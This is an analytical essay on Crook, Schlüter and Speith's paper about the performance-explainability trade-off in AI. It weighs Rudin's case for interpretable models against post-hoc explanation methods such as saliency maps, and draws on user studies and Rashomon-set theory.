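# Crook, Schlüter and Speith on the trade-off between performance and explainability in AI

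## What the trade-off claim says and who disputes it

Many researchers believe that machine learning models that perform better are harder to explain. They call this the performance-explainability trade-off, or often the accuracy-interpretability trade-off. Performance is how well a model does its task on some chosen measure, of which accuracy is the most familiar. Explainability is how far people can get information that lets them understand how the model reaches its outputs. For example, a bank might sort loan applicants with a handful of rules that fit on an index card, or with a neural network whose millions of numerical parameters come from automated training and mean nothing to a reader. Researchers call a model that is too complex for people to follow a black box.

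In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) ask whether the trade-off is real and what the answer means for people who plan AI systems. Barnaby Crook and Timo Speith worked in the philosophy department of the University of Bayreuth, and Maximilian Schlüter worked at a chair for programming systems in Dortmund. They wrote the nine-page paper for a requirements engineering audience, and it appeared in the workshop proceedings of the 2023 IEEE requirements engineering conference in Hannover.

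Requirements engineering is the part of software development that settles what a system has to do and how well. A functional requirement is something the system does, such as returning a credit decision. *Explainable software systems* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2022) adopts a definition of non-functional requirements, such as security or usability, as attributes of the system or constraints on it. Explainability came to be included among them through work such as *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (2019), by Köhl, Baum and colleagues, including Speith. It is classed as non-functional because requiring it limits how developers may build a system without changing the system's function.

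Non-functional requirements often conflict, and engineers are supposed to find and resolve the conflicts during requirements analysis. The trade-off interests them because if explainability reduces performance, somebody has to decide which to prioritise and how much of the other to give up. Otherwise, a client can simply ask for both. In 2022 Chazette and colleagues listed a trade-off between explainability and predictive accuracy as a fact, while noting that explanations can also help developers make a model more accurate. Speith reopened the question in 2023.

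How much performance is lost to explainability also depends on what the requirement is. Köhl and colleagues define an explainability requirement relative to a target group, a context and a particular aspect of the system. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it built a system that predicts the risk of cerebral palsy from three-minute videos of infants. The team's attempts to explain the inner workings of its image-recognition model did not satisfy the clinicians, but a simple graph of the predictions did, because they could use it to check the system against their own assessments. The team had finished the model before it designed the graph, so meeting this requirement did not reduce the model's accuracy. A requirement that clinicians be able to work out each prediction by hand would have ruled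 out the model.

### The usual case for a trade-off

An AI model can be explained in two ways, and Cynthia Rudin, a Duke University computer scientist and the best-known critic of the trade-off, gives an example of each. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes a complete model for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. An algorithm found these rules in data from Florida, and anyone can apply them by hand. The model is ante-hoc explainable, meaning that its developers built it so that people can follow it directly and the model itself serves as the explanation.

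A post-hoc explanation is produced after training for a model that people cannot follow directly. Rudin's example is a rejected loan applicant who learns that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. She then knows one change that would have reversed the decision, but not how the model weighs debt against income or uses the rest of her file. Rudin uses "interpretable" only for models that people can follow directly, and "explainable" for black boxes with explanations attached. Crook and colleagues use "explainability" for both and take no position on whether interpretability is something different.

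The case for the trade-off starts with the observation that most breakthroughs of the past decades in image recognition, speech, language and game playing came from large, complex models. The models people can read (rule lists, decision trees, linear classifiers) are simpler. Crook and colleagues give three reasons why the complex models are hard to understand.

A model's size affects how easily people can understand it. A reader can keep a decision tree with five branches in mind, but not one with five thousand. The type of representation matters too. Each node in a decision tree tests something with a name, such as whether the applicant is under 21, whereas a neural network spreads what it has learned over many units, and individual units need not represent anything a person would recognise.

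Features, the input variables a model works with, can also interact. In a linear model each feature adds its value times a fixed weight, so the contribution of age is the same whatever the other features are. If the model includes a term that multiplies age by income, the effect of age depends on income. With 20 features there are 190 such pairs, and a neural network can combine far more than two features at a time, in ways that are not simple products. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) reports the trade-off within a single family of models. Extending linear models with terms for non-linear relationships raised their accuracy but greatly increased the number of terms.

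Expressivity is the usual explanation for why a more complex model should perform better. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) counts one model as more expressive than another if it can approximate every function the other can, and treats lost expressivity as the basic drawback of interpretable models. But greater expressivity doesn't guarantee better performance. If the complex class of models contains everything in the simple class, its best member is at least as good as the best simple model, but not necessarily better, and with limited data a training procedure may not find that best member.

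In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a long survey of the field, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) say that more complex models perform better only when the function to be learned is itself complex and there are enough data, covering the range of possible values widely. Crook and colleagues cite this survey as taking the trade-off for granted. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues do assert the trade-off without qualification in their introduction, but they later discuss "myths and misconceptions" and add these conditions.

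### What PET claims

Crook and colleagues define the trade-off claim, which they abbreviate as PET, as the claim that for some real-world tasks, raising the performance of a model developed to do all or part of the task necessarily lowers its explainability, and raising its explainability necessarily lowers its performance.

The word "some" makes this a modest claim, since a single task would make it true. "Real-world" excludes trade-offs that exist only in theory or on artificial data sets, which do not help an engineer with a client. "Necessarily", taken at face value, makes the claim too strong. Suppose a developer has four candidate models for one task, with the invented figures below, and that the number of parts a reader must follow is a fair, if crude, measure of explainability.

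| Model | Accuracy | Parts to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Short rule list | 80% | 5 |
| Careless decision tree | 80% | 200 |
| Additive model (one curve per feature, added up) | 84% | 12 |
| Neural network | 90% | 1,000,000 |

A developer who starts with the careless tree can improve both performance and explainability by switching to the additive model. Such trees also exist in practice. Rudin complains that older tree-building methods may use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. So PET cannot be true of every model someone might have.

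The trade-off claim (PET) can be true on the Pareto frontier, the set of options that cannot be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. Here the frontier consists of the rule list, the additive model and the network. Along it, every gain in accuracy must reduce explainability, because otherwise one of the models would not be on the frontier. Crook and colleagues bring in the Pareto set themselves when they later add development time to the claim. The necessity in PET therefore follows from the definition of the frontier, and the substantive part is that the frontier has more than one point. If somebody found a rule list with five conditions and 90% accuracy, it would beat the other candidates, the frontier would shrink to that one model, and there would be no trade-off for this task.

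Read this way, PET is hard to deny. A model that predicts "no arrest" for everyone is about as explainable as a model can be, and on almost any task worth modelling something longer will be more accurate. Rudin's own method puts a price on the exchange. To find a good rule list or tree, she looks for the model that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model).

The number λ is the extra training error she would accept to make the model one term shorter. At λ = 0.01, another rule is added only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Even among models short enough to fit on a card, there is a trade-off between brevity and accuracy, at least on the training data.

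None of this weakens her position much, since she never held that a one-line model is as good as a ten-line one. The practical question is whether, on a given task, some model that people can still follow performs so close to the best black box that the difference is negligible. PET doesn't specify how large or how common the gap is, so it would be true whether the gap were 20 percentage points on most tasks or half a point on one.

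### Rudin's denial and the reply to it

Rudin calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, she advises using ante-hoc explainable models for high-stakes decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment, instead of explaining black boxes after the fact. Her evidence comes mostly from structured data with meaningful features, such as tables that record age, debt or number of prior offences. She reports that once analysts have prepared such data properly, there is often no significant difference in performance between neural networks or large ensembles of trees and much simpler classifiers. Sometimes the interpretable models are more accurate, because people who can read a model notice faults in the data and fix them.

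She is more cautious about computer vision, where she grants that deep learning brought major gains and claims only that developers can build some forms of interpretability into models without losing accuracy. She also allows that some high-stakes domain might need a complete black box, though she had not encountered one in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy reliability and financial risk.

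Rudin denies that the trade-off holds for all tasks, or as a general rule. PET is the claim that it holds for some, so the two positions can both be true. They are both true if tables of loan data show a negligible performance gap while image recognition shows a large one. To contradict PET, Rudin would have to claim that no real task has a trade-off, but she allows that there may be a domain for black boxes. She and the defenders of the trade-off still disagree about how common and how large it is, which are empirical questions.

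Rudin's later paper, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), narrows the disagreement further. It limits her denial of the trade-off to problems with noisy outcomes, where the same inputs can go with different results, and says that enormously complex neural networks dominate vision and language. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* also finds no strict trade-off for tabular data. Barbiero (2026) makes a broader denial in *The Standard Interpretable Model*. He calls the trade-off "an artefact of model design" and presents language models that match equivalent opaque ones while satisfying his constraints for interpretability. Language is one of the areas where the defenders' case is strongest, but how much his results settle depends on whether one accepts those constraints as what interpretability requires.

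Rudin criticises the evidence for the trade-off. The most familiar picture of it is a chart that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, used in 2016 to launch a programme on explainable AI. It plots types of model by accuracy and explainability, with neural networks high on accuracy and low on explainability and decision trees the other way round. Rudin points out that the chart is not based on data and that its axes have no units. She also doubts that any fair experiment would produce it, and argues that comparing a tree-building algorithm from 1984 with a deep learning model from 2018 would not show that interpretable models are less accurate.

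She is right about the data, but DARPA did not claim otherwise. Gunning's 2016 slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, mark explainability as "notional". Three years later, Gunning and Aha's account of the programme, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, called the picture a notional graph and said only that there "seems to be" an inherent tension. Her criticism applies to anyone who treated the graph as a finding, but a properly measured version might still slope the same way on some tasks.

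Crook and colleagues reject both the view that the trade-off is a simple fact and the view that it does not exist. They give the case for the trade-off about a page and spend most of the rest of the paper on Rudin's low opinion of post-hoc explanation, her confidence in carefully built features, and her argument that where many models do almost equally well, one of them is probably simple. They write that their aim is "not to directly disagree with Rudin's conclusion", but they find her reasons inadequate. They accept that high-stakes work justifies the extra time and expertise that good explainable models take. Their own proposal, PET+, keeps the trade-off claim for some real-world tasks and adds that it holds for a given amount of development time.

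PET does not restrict how a model becomes explainable, so post-hoc explanations count. *Improving Explanations* (2026) notes that post-hoc methods leave a model's accuracy unchanged, although some are less faithful to what the model does. If such explanations were good enough, a developer could explain a black box without losing any performance. Rudin thinks they are not, so her denial of PET has to rest entirely on accurate simple models. Crook and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations and are more hopeful about them, but the better these explanations become, the fewer tasks PET will be true for.

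## Whether a black box can be explained after training

Rudin objects that post-hoc explanations do not match what the model computes, leave out too much of it, and do little to help people. Crook and colleagues think she underestimates them on all three counts.

### Fidelity

Fidelity is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually computes. In *How to Evaluate Explainability?*, Speith (2022) had already proposed fidelity, comprehensibility and assessability as criteria for judging whether a system is explainable. Rudin argues that no post-hoc explanation can be completely faithful. Such an explanation would equal the black box, so developers could use it in place of the original. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%, and since users cannot tell which cases those are, she concludes that they cannot trust the explanation.

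Rudin has shown that an explanation cannot be simpler than the model, complete, and correct everywhere, unless the model was needlessly complicated. Her argument works for the kind of explanation she has in mind, a second model that imitates the first, but it does not cover statements about a single decision. Anyone who can run the bank's model can check whether "You would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt" is true of it. If it is true, the bank still needs the model, because the statement covers only one applicant.

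Rudin's example from criminal justice does not depend on this argument. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Both are correlated with race in the data, so an explanation model could match the predictions fairly well but wrongly explain them with a rule that someone will be arrested "because they are black". She thinks journalists at ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk tool that American courts use. They fitted a linear model that included race to its scores, then claimed that COMPAS itself depended on race. Crook and colleagues describe the opposite danger, in which a model denies someone medical treatment because of a racial bias and an unfaithful explanation hides the bias.

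Crook, Schlüter and Speith accept that the worry may hold for model-agnostic methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, but reply that model-specific methods, which use its internal structure, can do better. This distinction doesn't quite capture what goes wrong in the recidivism explanation, which uses race, a variable the model never receives. A model-agnostic method that varied only the inputs the model does receive could not make that mistake, though it could make others. Model-specific methods also need access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have when a company keeps its model secret.

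Crook and colleagues rely on tests from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) as evidence that some model-specific methods are faithful. A saliency map is a heat map of the pixels that most influence how an image is classified. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much a score, such as the one for "bird", would change if a pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM also uses gradients, but at a late layer of the network, and produces a coarser map. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values as it works backward through the network, which makes the map look cleaner.

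Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that a map that explains a trained network should change if the network loses what it has learned. In one test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down towards the input. This took 17 steps in Inception v3, a large image classifier. In the other test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

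Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, so these methods passed. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps. The maps from both methods stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model. Integrated Gradients, which sums gradients over scaled versions of the image, had a mixed result. The signs of the pixel values lost all relation to those in the original map, but a viewer could still make out the bird.

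Crook and colleagues write that the successful methods "demonstrated fidelity by passing the check", but Adebayo and colleagues offer the tests only as a way to rule methods out. Even a method that produced fresh random noise for every network would pass. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that such noise gets close to the best possible score on one of the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues used.

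Failing the randomisation test is not conclusive either. Binder and colleagues also covered parts of images with blurred patches and checked whether the network's output changed most where the maps were brightest. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient on this test. They explain the conflict between the two tests by noting that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, a faithful map should not highlight it either before or after the upper layers are randomised.

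Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of images for earlier failures of the sanity check. When a photograph contains one centred object, even an untrained network's map may reasonably highlight it. They built tasks with two objects, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one, so it passed the check.

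*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, asks researchers for a sanity check and a separate measure of faithfulness. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines a faithful map as one that identifies all the image regions that substantially influence the output and no others. Researchers usually test this by removing the highlighted regions, but the altered image may be unlike anything in the network's training data, and that alone may change the output. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): From Inherent Explainability to Large Language Models* (2025) reports that faithfulness measures often give conflicting results, and that a deliberately wrong map called Fake-CAM can score higher than leading methods.

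So Rudin is wrong that post-hoc explanations must be unfaithful to the model, but Crook and colleagues have not shown that any saliency method is faithful. Anyone who wants to rely on a saliency map in a high-stakes system still has to show that it is faithful to that system's model.

### Completeness

An accurate explanation can still be incomplete. Crook and colleagues concede that saliency maps do badly on completeness. The maps pick out the most important features and may miss weaker ones, and an auditor may be looking for just such a weak influence, such as that of race. Rudin objects on different grounds that knowing which part of an image matters to a network does not tell anyone what the network does with it, and adding every weak influence to the map would not meet that objection.

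Crook and colleagues also point to methods that examine the inside of the network. Feature visualization generates an image that activates a chosen unit or layer as strongly as possible. If the image is full of curves, the unit probably detects curves. Researchers on the Circuits project, which began in 2020, combined such images with the weights between units to work out what groups of connected units compute. Crook and colleagues believe that systematic work of this kind yields faithful and complete explanations of a network's internal structure.

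This claim is too strong. They cite only one project to support it, and no test of how faithful that project's explanations are. An image that maximises a unit's activation shows what the unit responds to most, but not everything it responds to. If a unit responded most to dog faces and slightly less to the fronts of cars, the image would show dog faces, and an analyst who stopped there would miss the response to cars. Tracing the connections can correct such mistakes, but explaining some of a network's units falls far short of explaining the network.

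Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) starts from a concept the user chooses, such as stripes. The user supplies images with and without stripes, and the method finds the direction in the network's internal activations that separates them. It then measures how often a small step in that direction would raise the score for a class such as "zebra". This comes closer to what Rudin wants, because the user learns that stripes count in favour of "zebra" and not just where the stripes are.

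Crook and colleagues say TCAV can detect arbitrary biases, but it covers only the concepts somebody thinks to test. The mistake in the recidivism example could also recur. If most of the women in the sample photographs have long hair, the direction labelled "female" may partly represent long hair.

Explanations like these are hard to check because nobody knows the correct one in advance. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) compared three ways of scoring them by applying each to a perfect explanation and to two randomised ones. Only SURF gave lower scores as the explanations got worse. The paper did not test TCAV or circuits, but its result is a reason to distrust a good faithfulness score until someone has tested the scoring method.

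Crook and colleagues also argue that a partial explanation can be better for its recipient than a complete one. If the partial explanation reveals a fault, nobody needs the rest, and a complete explanation might overwhelm the reader or hide the fault. They add that people prefer explanations that give a few relevant causes. Their argument is good when the aim is to find faults. If a skin cancer classifier turns out to rely on the ruler that doctors place beside a mole, its developer can act on that without knowing what else it relies on. But a bank that must show that its model makes no use of ethnicity, however slight, needs a complete explanation, such as a short rule list.

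### Usefulness

Rudin illustrates her doubts about saliency maps with a photograph of a Siberian husky. The map for the label "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". She says such maps tend to highlight edges whatever the label. She also says researchers mislead people when they show only the map for the correct label, because that map could look just as convincing if the model were always wrong.

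Crook and colleagues accept that this may make maps unsuitable for some purposes, but reply that maps can still reveal when a model relies on something irrelevant. If a map highlights a photographer's watermark and not the horse beside it, the developer has good reason to worry. Rudin comes close to agreeing, as she grants that maps can help determine which parts of an image a classifier does not use.

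User experiments can test whether explanations help. For *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!* (2022), Herm, Heinrich and colleagues trained five types of model on two medical tasks, predicting heart disease from 13 features of 303 patients and detecting tumours in 3,762 brain scans. About 100 medical students per task rated, from 1 to 7, how good an explanation each model offered without post-hoc help.

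| Model | Heart: accuracy | Heart: median rating | Brain: accuracy | Brain: median rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 63% | 4 | 44% | 3 |
| Decision tree | 74% | 6 | 58% | 4 |
| Support vector machine | 82% | 3.5 | 66% | 3 |
| Random forest (many trees combined) | 78% | 5 | 66% | 4 |
| Neural network | 84% | 2 | 89% | 2 |

The ratings do not fall steadily as accuracy rises. The random forest was more accurate and rated higher than linear regression in both tasks, although the students did not see all of its trees. The neural network was the most accurate and rated lowest in both. On the brain scans, however, the simple models were weak baselines. Linear regression did worse than always answering "no tumour", which would have been right for 55% of the scans.

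In a second experiment, 98 people rated post-hoc explanations of the neural network for brain scans. The median rating was 2 with no explanation and 6 with either a map highlighting the area behind the prediction or similar scans shown with their predictions. No simple model had scored above 4 on the scans, so by this measure the most accurate model was also the best explained, and the trade-off disappeared. But the participants rated how good the explanations seemed, and people can like an explanation that is false. Herm and colleagues did not measure whether anyone understood the model or made better decisions.

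Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested understanding more directly. They used two simple types of model and two black boxes to predict which Portuguese students were at risk of failing and what houses in King County, Washington, were worth. Participants had to anticipate the model's output for a particular student or house and name the feature that most affected it. The study collected 160 observations for each kind of model in each domain.

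Bell and colleagues found no significant difference in explainability between simple models and black boxes, and people working with black boxes got the best scores on both tasks. This was true with and without SHAP, a post-hoc method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. People who saw a decision tree often named the feature at its root, even when another feature mattered more. Choosing a simple model also sacrificed little accuracy, since the black boxes did better only on measures specific to the task, such as precision among the 25% of cases ranked highest.

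These results count against the assumption that people understand a model better because it is simple. They are weaker evidence for post-hoc explanation, since people also did well with black boxes that came with no explanation. Someone can also learn to guess a model's outputs without knowing how it reaches them, but a defendant who wants to contest a risk score needs to know how the model reached it.

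The evidence on saliency maps is less encouraging. In a 50-person experiment for the original TCAV paper, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), people used saliency maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a network. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, found that other types of explanation usually outperformed saliency maps. Doctors who use a classifier to read scans have a task about the image, and the review's journal version (2025) found that the maps helped less often with such tasks than with tasks about the AI.

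In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (2025), Kares, Speith and colleagues asked 166 people with technical degrees to estimate an image classifier's accuracy using saliency maps from Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or the model-agnostic method LIME. Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the groups. Grad-CAM improved people's abilities most. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the sanity checks, did best on mathematical metrics, including those for fidelity.

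An engineer who chose a method by its metrics would therefore have picked one that helped people less. *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, by Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, observes that researchers still do not agree on what the maps are for, which may be part of the problem.

### Explanations that exist but are not simple

Even if post-hoc methods recovered everything a network computes, the result might still be too complicated to follow. In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, a paper on neural networks in neuroscience, Crook and Kästner separate two reasons why a network can be hard to understand. The first is that automated training produces a working network without showing anyone how it works, so no explanation is given. The second is that very many parts interact, so the explanation is complicated. Post-hoc analysis can in principle supply a missing explanation, but it cannot simplify a complicated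 one.

Crook and Kästner are replying to the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who argues that models of neural systems are either very intelligible or predictively accurate, but not both. She thinks writing out a network's equations would not help, because they would have too many non-linear terms. Crook and Kästner grant that there might be a trade-off between how well a single model predicts and how easily people understand it, but they deny that this trade-off extends to the phenomenon scientists use the model to study.

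In Crook and Kästner's example, five factors determine how a system behaves. Bob predicts the behaviour by adding up two of them, and he understands his model perfectly. Alice's model has all five with the right weights, but she makes arithmetic mistakes and always forgets the fifth factor. To use invented numbers, if the correct answer is 27, Bob might get 20 and Alice 25. Alice understands her model less well than Bob understands his, but she understands the system better. Crook and Kästner say that whether complex models deepen scientists' understanding in this way is an empirical question, but they claim that nothing in principle prevents it.

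This defence suits a scientist, who uses the model to understand the brain. A rejected loan applicant wants to understand the model itself, because it made the decision. The paper's concession about single models, which is close to PET, is more relevant to her. If she only needs to know what change would reverse the decision, a post-hoc explanation can show this without reducing the model's accuracy. If a court has to be able to follow the whole model, even a perfect explanation of a complicated network will not be enough.

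## Whether an equally accurate simple model exists

A court that has to understand the whole model needs a simple one, and it faces a trade-off only if the simple model is less accurate. Rudin thinks that for most high-stakes problems someone could build a simple model that is just as accurate. Crook and colleagues doubt that this holds everywhere, mainly because of developments in image recognition and language.

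### Hidden patterns

Rudin suspects that people overrate black boxes because these models seem to uncover "hidden patterns" in the data. She does not define the phrase, but Crook and colleagues take it to mean complex, non-linear or distributed combinations of input features that help predict the outcome. In a distributed combination, no single feature carries the information.

Rudin argues that if a pattern is important enough to improve a black box's predictions, an interpretable model might find it too, provided the researcher is skilled enough to build one. Crook and colleagues respond with the history of AI. Early researchers had little computing power and small data sets, so they designed features by hand or derived simple ones with general-purpose methods such as clustering. Decades of this work never produced adequate results in image recognition or language. Deep learning did, because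 the networks learned features from the data. Language models then began to write coherent text as developers added parameters. Crook and colleagues think this is most likely because larger models learn subtle dependencies between words that are hard to state but necessary for predicting the next word.

They add that people often cannot write down the features they use. Almost anyone can tell a cat from a dog, but to program a computer to do the same, a programmer would have to define a pointed ear in terms of pixels, and people do not reason about pixels. Even if someone defined a few such features, there might be far too many to encode by hand.

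This history is good evidence that hand-made features are not enough for vision and language. It is weaker evidence against interpretable models, because a model can learn its features and still be partly readable. Rudin describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. The network adds up the weighted similarities to reach its answer, and she reports that such networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were derived from. A user can see which parts of the photographs it compared, but the similarity scores depend on many layers that nobody can read, so a court could not follow the model from start to finish.

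Rudin also warns that a hidden pattern may be an accident of the data. She mentions a chest X-ray network that relied on the word "portable", which appeared in some images and indicated the type of X-ray machine. Crook and colleagues share the concern, but cite theoretical work suggesting that neural networks often avoid overfitting (learning the noise in their training data) even when they have more parameters than training examples. Avoiding overfitting would not solve the X-ray problem, because the word "portable" could be just as useful on new images from the same hospitals. The network could therefore pass an ordinary test for overfitting and still fail elsewhere.

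### Manholes and prisoners

Rudin's confidence comes from applied work. In 2007 she began working on a project to predict fires and explosions in New York City's manholes, using trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and cable records going back to the late nineteenth century. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Rudin recalls that more complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a simple linear method. The models improved because power engineers could read the simple ones and comment on them, which helped the team correct the data and build better features. In the end, the most accurate models were sparse, meaning they used few features.

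The manhole project is compatible with the history of deep learning because records of cables and past faults already describe things an engineer can name, whereas a single pixel means nothing by itself.

Her other main case is the three-rule list for predicting arrests, which was produced by CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best possible rule list. The list uses only age, sex and prior offences, and COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but their true and false positive rates are similar on data from Broward County, Florida. Long questionnaires are also more likely to contain mistakes. If people mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

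COMPAS is a weak benchmark, however. Rudin says that experts designed it without a machine learning algorithm, and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that a free three-rule model can be as accurate as a secret commercial one, which matters to courts, but not that it matches the best black box. As evidence for that, she cites other studies of reoffending in which standard and interpretable machine learning methods were about equally accurate.

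### The Rashomon set argument

Rudin also has a general argument for why accurate simple models should be common. It draws on what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. Breiman took the name from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a class of models F as

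R(F, θ) = { f in F : error(f) ≤ lowest error in F + θ }.

They measure error on the training data, and θ is a small margin that the analyst chooses. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of all models in F that are in this set. Suppose F contains 100,000 models, the best one misclassifies 20% of the training cases, and θ is one percentage point. The Rashomon set then contains every model with an error of 21% or less. If there are 1,000 such models, the Rashomon ratio is 1%.

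Rudin's argument runs as follows:

1. Finite data often allow many models that are close to the best but make different predictions, so the Rashomon set is large.
2. A large and varied Rashomon set probably contains models that simpler models can approximate well.
3. A good enough approximation is nearly as accurate as the original, so it belongs to the Rashomon set too.
4. Accurate interpretable models therefore often exist.

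Credit data illustrate the first premise. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to explain black boxes, and according to Rudin the organisers did not expect an accurate interpretable model to exist. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, report these results on the competition's data:

| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% |
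| Decision tree with 7 leaves | about 72% |
| Neural network with 8 layers | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees (many trees added up) | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% |

Most of these differences were smaller than the variation between test samples, which was about two percentage points. The models also used the data differently. Scrambling one measure of debt raised logistic regression's loss by 23% but did not change the additive model's.

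### What the theorems and experiments support

Rudin's two main assumptions are that Rashomon sets are typically large and that large ones contain simple models. Crook and colleagues object that she gives no rigorous argument for either, and say one could just as well assume the opposite. They discuss the Rashomon ratio, but not the theorems that Semenova and colleagues proved about it.

One theorem compares a complex class of models with a simple class inside it. It assumes that some simple model comes within a margin γ of the best complex model's error on the whole population, not just on the training data. For errors measured between 0 and 1, the best simple model's training error is then, with high probability, at most

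best population error in the complex class + γ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2n),

where n is the number of training cases and ε is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. With 10,000 cases and a 1% risk, the last term is about 1.5 percentage points. But the theorem assumes that a good simple model exists, which is the point in dispute. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check this assumption, because nobody can measure the error on the whole population.

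Another theorem uses the size of the Rashomon set to show that a good simple model exists, treating the simple class as a random sample of the complex one. In the example with 100,000 models, if 1% are good, a random sample of 526 has a better than 99% chance of including a good one. If 0.1% are good, the sample must have about 5,156 models for the same chance. Semenova and colleagues call this set-up artificial. Short decision trees are not a random sample of all decision trees, and they could all be bad.

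Their most relevant theorem does not use the random sample. It assumes that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and that models close to each other have similar losses. Under these assumptions, the larger the Rashomon set, the more simple models it must contain. This makes Rudin's second and third premises precise, but the result depends mainly on the assumption that there is always a simple model close by. Rudin and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because decision trees can approximate any function, but trees can do this only if they may grow as large as necessary.

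The experiments are more persuasive. Semenova and colleagues used 52 public data sets, 38 for classification and 14 for predicting numbers. As they allowed deeper trees or higher-degree polynomials, the training error typically fell and then levelled off, after which the Rashomon ratio dropped, meaning that the added complexity brought in mostly bad models. They also compared five standard algorithms on the 38 classification data sets. Wherever the Rashomon ratio was large, the algorithms performed within about five percentage points of one another, though they sometimes performed similarly when it was small too.

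These results favour Rudin on tabular data, though a difference of five points can matter greatly in medicine. The "large" ratios were only around 10⁻³⁷ percent of decision trees with a depth of seven. At that ratio, the random-sample theorem would require a simple class of more than 10³⁹ models, so it does not explain why simple models did well. Crook and colleagues are right that nobody has proved Rudin's premises in general, but the evidence on tabular data makes those premises more plausible than their opposites.

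### How noise could produce simple models

In October 2023, three months after Crook and colleagues posted their paper, Semenova, Chen and colleagues proposed in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that Rashomon sets are often large because of noise, meaning randomness in the outcomes. For example, whether someone commits another crime after leaving prison may depend on whether they find a job, which no record can show in advance.

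In their explanation, noise first raises the variance of a model's loss. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases, and noise then flips 20% of the outcomes at random. The model will be wrong in 26% of cases, and the variance of its loss will rise from 0.09 to about 0.19. Higher variance tends to widen the gap between performance on the training data and on new data. The analyst notices this gap when testing the model on data kept aside, and switches to a simpler class of models. In simulations on four data sets, this kind of testing led to the choice of shallower trees as the noise increased.

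Finally, simpler classes have larger Rashomon ratios, because the number of bad models grows faster than the number of good ones as a class becomes more complex. Semenova and colleagues showed this on 19 data sets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. When a larger share of the models are good, the analyst may be able to find an even simpler good one.

Semenova and colleagues admit that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. In their bound on the gap between training and true error, the term that depends on noise also shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training cases, so 100 times as much data reduces it to a tenth. With enough data, a complex model may stop overfitting even on a noisy problem, and their argument then gives no reason to expect a simple model to be as accurate.

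### Size and search time

Crook and colleagues also object that a decision tree does not stay explainable if it grows without limit. Rudin would agree, since she penalises size when she searches for models, and by 2025 she counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper.

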